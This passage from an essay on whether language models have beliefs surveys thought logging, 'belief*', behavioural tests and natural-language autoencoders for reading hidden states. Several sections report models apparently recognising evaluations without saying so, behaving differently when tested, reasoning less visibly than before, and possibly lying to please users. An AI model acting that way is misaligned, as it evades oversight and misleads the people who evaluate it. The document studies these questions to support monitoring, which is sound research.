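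Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a credence belongs to the trained model, to one conversation with it, or to a character that the model plays. They let a model reason about a case, then generated several continuations from the same point and compared their credences. Credences changed substantially during reasoning, so a conversation can have a credence that differs from the one the model would express at the start.

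The same method could separate Darwin's beliefs from the model's. Researchers could ask many different questions about the aether, with and without the prompt to play Darwin. The answers given as Darwin might fit a single high credence in the aether, while the answers given without the prompt fit a single low one. On Dennett's account, the high credence would then belong to the character, and it would be wrong to say that the model believes in the aether.

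## Keeping, qualifying or replacing the borrowed words

Philosophers and interpretability researchers who agree that mental words can mislead still disagree about whether to use them. Some would keep "believes" and "wants" because they expect these words to explain AI systems as well as they explain people. Others would explicitly qualify the words, describe behaviour instead, or coin new terms.

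### Logging a system's thoughts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes the fullest case for keeping the words. If researchers find only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, they can't tell whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so they need to know the whole proposition. They also need to know the model's attitude to that proposition, because a system that believes a certain group is often denied loans may be well informed, while a system that has this as its goal is discriminating.

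Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", in which a second program lists a system's propositional attitudes over time. In a simple example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A practical log could be limited to the attitudes active at the time. Ideally, it would also link each entry to the earlier entries that were the reasons for it.

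The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers can record every weight and activation of a language model.

No existing method produces such a log. Standard probes test one proposition at a time and don't obviously extend to goals. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but most of these seem to be concepts at best. A "sycophancy" feature, for example, may only mark that a model is flattering someone, which the model could do without having the concept of sycophancy. Chalmers is more encouraged by a 2024 method that finds names and countries in the hidden states, works out which belong together, and outputs propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But it finds only the kinds of proposition its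 designers chose in advance.

Chalmers argues that researchers can study "generalized" attitudes in AI systems even if those systems have no minds. Even a thermostat has such attitudes, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. This avoids the objection that AI systems can't believe anything because they have no minds, but it also limits what researchers can conclude from a log. A thermostat's "belief" about the temperature is no reason to think it could be sincere or change its mind after an argument.

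Chalmers expects one principle to carry over from people to AI systems: a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. If a system follows this principle, a log of its beliefs and goals helps safety researchers predict its actions, which is why they want such a log. Whether a given model follows the principle closely enough for such predictions is an empirical question.

### Representations without settled goals

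In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations according to each of the leading theories, including those based on information, structure and selection. But they think it is still open whether the models have robust dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires.

They don't regard the lack of a body as a serious obstacle, because a person who could act only by writing messages could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT offered more after playing the role of the other player. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to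 describe this in terms of beliefs and intentions. But users set the agents' goals, and training, system instructions and prompts all influence their behaviour without a clear order of priority.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the model having a single goal. One response is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This response fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's credences can change as it reasons, but it implies that a belief found in one conversation may be weak evidence about beliefs in the next.

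The other response is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it by saying things it doesn't believe. Inconsistent answers would then be evidence of lying, not of a lack of beliefs. But if any inconsistency can be explained as a lie, inconsistency can never be evidence that the model lacks beliefs, so this response needs independent evidence of what the model believes.

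### Several readings of the same system

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, questions whether there is one correct thought log. It draws on an argument by W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson that incompatible sets of attitudes can fit the evidence about an agent equally well. For example, a chess program that keeps losing may want to win but misjudge its moves, or it may want to lose and judge them well. If nothing about the program settles which is true, the log depends on the interpreter's choices.

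In this case researchers could find out more by telling the program which move wins and seeing whether it plays that move or avoids it. They could also look inside the program, as Chalmers intends. If it scores each move, plays the highest-scoring one, and scores moves correctly in easy positions, it probably wants to win and gets confused in hard ones.

Such examples don't refute the abstract's argument, which is that even an agent's behaviour and internal organisation together may fail to single out one set of attitudes. This matters more if the competing logs lead to different predictions, but then an experiment can help to decide between them. If the predictions are the same in every situation, a safety researcher loses little by choosing either log, though it would be wrong to present the chosen one as the only correct account of what the system believes.

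### Belief with an asterisk

Someone who predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent is taking what Dennett called the "intentional stance". People who reject Dennett's account of belief can still take this stance and claim only that it predicts behaviour.

Shanahan's 2022 paper *Talking About Large Language Models* warns that using psychological words is riskier with language models than with simpler devices. Nobody is misled by the remark that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but a chatbot's fluent answers make it tempting to take such remarks literally. A model may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan points out that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. Goldstein and Levinstein reply, much as Levinstein and Herrmann did, that representing the world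 could help a model predict text. Even so, the prediction alone is weak evidence that the model knows where Burundi is.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, suggests the qualified term "belief*", which leaves out conscious experience. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief, a believer's internal architecture doesn't matter, because people ask about beliefs to know what others will do, feel and infer. Conscious experience does matter, since feelings count, but Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers will agree any time soon on whether AI systems have it.

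Roughly, a language model has the belief* that P if it:

- consistently says P when asked, and rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- often brings up P, or what follows from P, when this is relevant to something else it is writing;
- continues to do so until it receives evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and changed its answer to cobalt. The model had no stable belief* about this, though Schwitzgebel thought language models were already reliable enough to believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models may well do better, and researchers can check by applying the same conditions.

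The term "belief*" would also be useful for describing robots. If someone secretly moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, the robot may return to the old drawer, find it empty and ask whether anybody has moved them. Its belief* about the pills explains this behavior.

Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, until "belief" means what "belief*" means now. People would then need other words to distinguish conscious from unconscious systems. While the meaning is changing, some readers will still take "belief" to imply consciousness, and a writer could easily equivocate between the two senses. Stating which of Baker and colleagues' three levels of representation one means is a similar precaution, and is as easy to leave out of a title or summary as the asterisk.

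### Testing behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers need to look at behavior to identify belief in a model. Researchers usually list the features of belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, and search for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede object that a state of acceptance in Bratman's sense could have them too, since it also influences what a model says, may occur in many domains and is fairly coherent. Philosophers tell the two apart by how a person behaves in different contexts. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance may vary with the stakes.

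Researchers could therefore give a model the same evidence about a ladder and vary how far someone might fall. A change in the model's advice would not by itself show mere acceptance, because a model with a steady credence of 0.95 that the ladder is safe should also recommend a check when the fall would be fatal and not when it would be harmless. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to estimate the credence independently, for example with Smolin and Wilder's method.

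Friedman and Duede borrow their view of method from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. They adjust this field to avoid jamming one another. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that these signals resemble those from other fish, while prey produces narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. They learned what to look for inside the animal by studying its behaviour.

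For language models, this means varying the instructions, the wording of prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. In a 2025 experiment that Friedman and Duede describe, researchers asked models for their views, for example on banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models debated the subject or read about it, then answered and chose again. Both their stated views and their choices shifted. The paper's title, "Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models", attributes beliefs to the models, but Friedman and Duede say the result can be stated without doing so. They also accept that results from one context may not hold in another, and consider this caution appropriate.

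The argument about acceptance is a good objection to conclusions from a single probing experiment, but it is less convincing against probes in general, because researchers can run a probe in many contexts, as Schouten and colleagues did with different premises. Friedman and Duede say only that designing a suitable dataset would be a research project in itself.

Behavioural tests also have a weakness, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, because a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Researchers began looking at hidden states partly for this reason, so the two kinds of evidence are most useful together.

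### New words for machine concepts

In a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. If so, existing words may not fit what a model has learned, and qualifying a word like "belief" will not help. They recommend coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

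In one demonstration, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained the vector for that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Including the word in a prompt then controlled the length of the answer. Another new word made the answers more varied. Unlike "attention", such a word has no associations from psychology, and anyone can test what it does.

However, people already had the concepts of length and variety. It is harder to teach people a concept that only a machine has. Somebody would have to explain it in existing words or with many examples, and readers might then interpret it as the nearest human concept, with all its associations. McDermott's G0034 likewise means nothing to readers until someone defines it.

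### Tools that put hidden states into sentences

Some recent tools describe hidden states in ordinary language, so mental words can appear in the data as well as in a researcher's interpretation. *LatentQA* describes a language model fine-tuned to answer open-ended questions about activations, using activations paired with questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose main training needs no such answers.

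Their tool consists of two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first receives a hidden state h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and computes a vector ĥ, which should be as close as possible to h. They train both copies to reduce the average squared distance between h and ĥ, and measure success by

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

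where h̄ is the average hidden state. If the second copy always guessed the average, the score would be 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, explains that researchers can't check a description of the model's state directly because they don't know what the state encodes, so they reconstruct the state from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the state, but not that it is true when read as English. In principle, the two copies of the model could develop a private code in which "cheese" stood for a line break.

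Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the tool on Claude-written summaries of texts and later penalised some changes in its output, both to keep the descriptions readable. The descriptions kept the short paragraphs and bold headings of those summaries through the rest of the training. Psychological vocabulary could persist in the same way, so the word "suspects" in a description is not good evidence that the hidden state works like a suspicion.

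Better evidence comes from interventions. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of one of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, with matching changes such as "carrots" to "cheese". They had the second copy turn both versions into vectors, then steered the model along the difference between the vectors. At a high enough strength, this worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

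The descriptions can also be useful when nobody knows whether their mental terms are accurate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. They could confirm this by reading the data, without knowing whether the model had really suspected anything about the user.

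The descriptions contain errors too. For a text about a dynasty, the tool might describe a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated for several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Another tool finds concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize", as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) put it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compare these concepts to information that is consciously accessible to people, but say the comparison is purely functional and take no position on subjective experience. Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a concept active in the model as a word "on its mind". Readers who see only that phrase could easily miss that the comparison is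 purely functional.

Anthropic has practical reasons to want such tools. In December, Jack Lindsey reported growing concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of what they do (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's hidden states directly. Lindsey also writes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking"; the quotation marks are Lindsey's.

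### One claim in three versions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool revealed cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". But they write that they cannot check such findings against the truth because the model's beliefs are "unobservable". They did observe that the tool's descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often after they had made the evaluations more realistic.

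Researchers could keep the mental vocabulary by using the format of Chalmers's log and writing, "Claude judged that this was an evaluation, and did not say so." This wording shows why the finding matters, since a model that judges it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise. But it attributes to Claude a whole proposition and an attitude towards it. The same descriptions could result from a state that registers only that the text resembles a test, not whether it is one.

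A qualified version would be, "Claude had an unspoken belief* that this was an evaluation." This avoids any claim about consciousness and makes clear which further tests are needed, such as whether Claude gives the same answer when asked directly and draws the obvious conclusions. Without those tests, the claim goes beyond the evidence. Asking Claude whether it is being tested could also suggest to it that it is. A more modest version would be that Claude's hidden states represent at Level 1 whether the text is an evaluation. The comparison with real use supports this well but doesn't show whether Claude uses the information.

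Researchers can also replace the mental words: "The conversation was called a test in the tool's description of Claude's hidden states, but not in Claude's reply." Anyone with the description and the reply can check this, whatever they think belief is. But the sentence no longer gives a reason to distrust the evaluation. For that, the researchers would need a further result, such as evidence that Claude behaves better in conversations with such descriptions than in otherwise similar ones without them.
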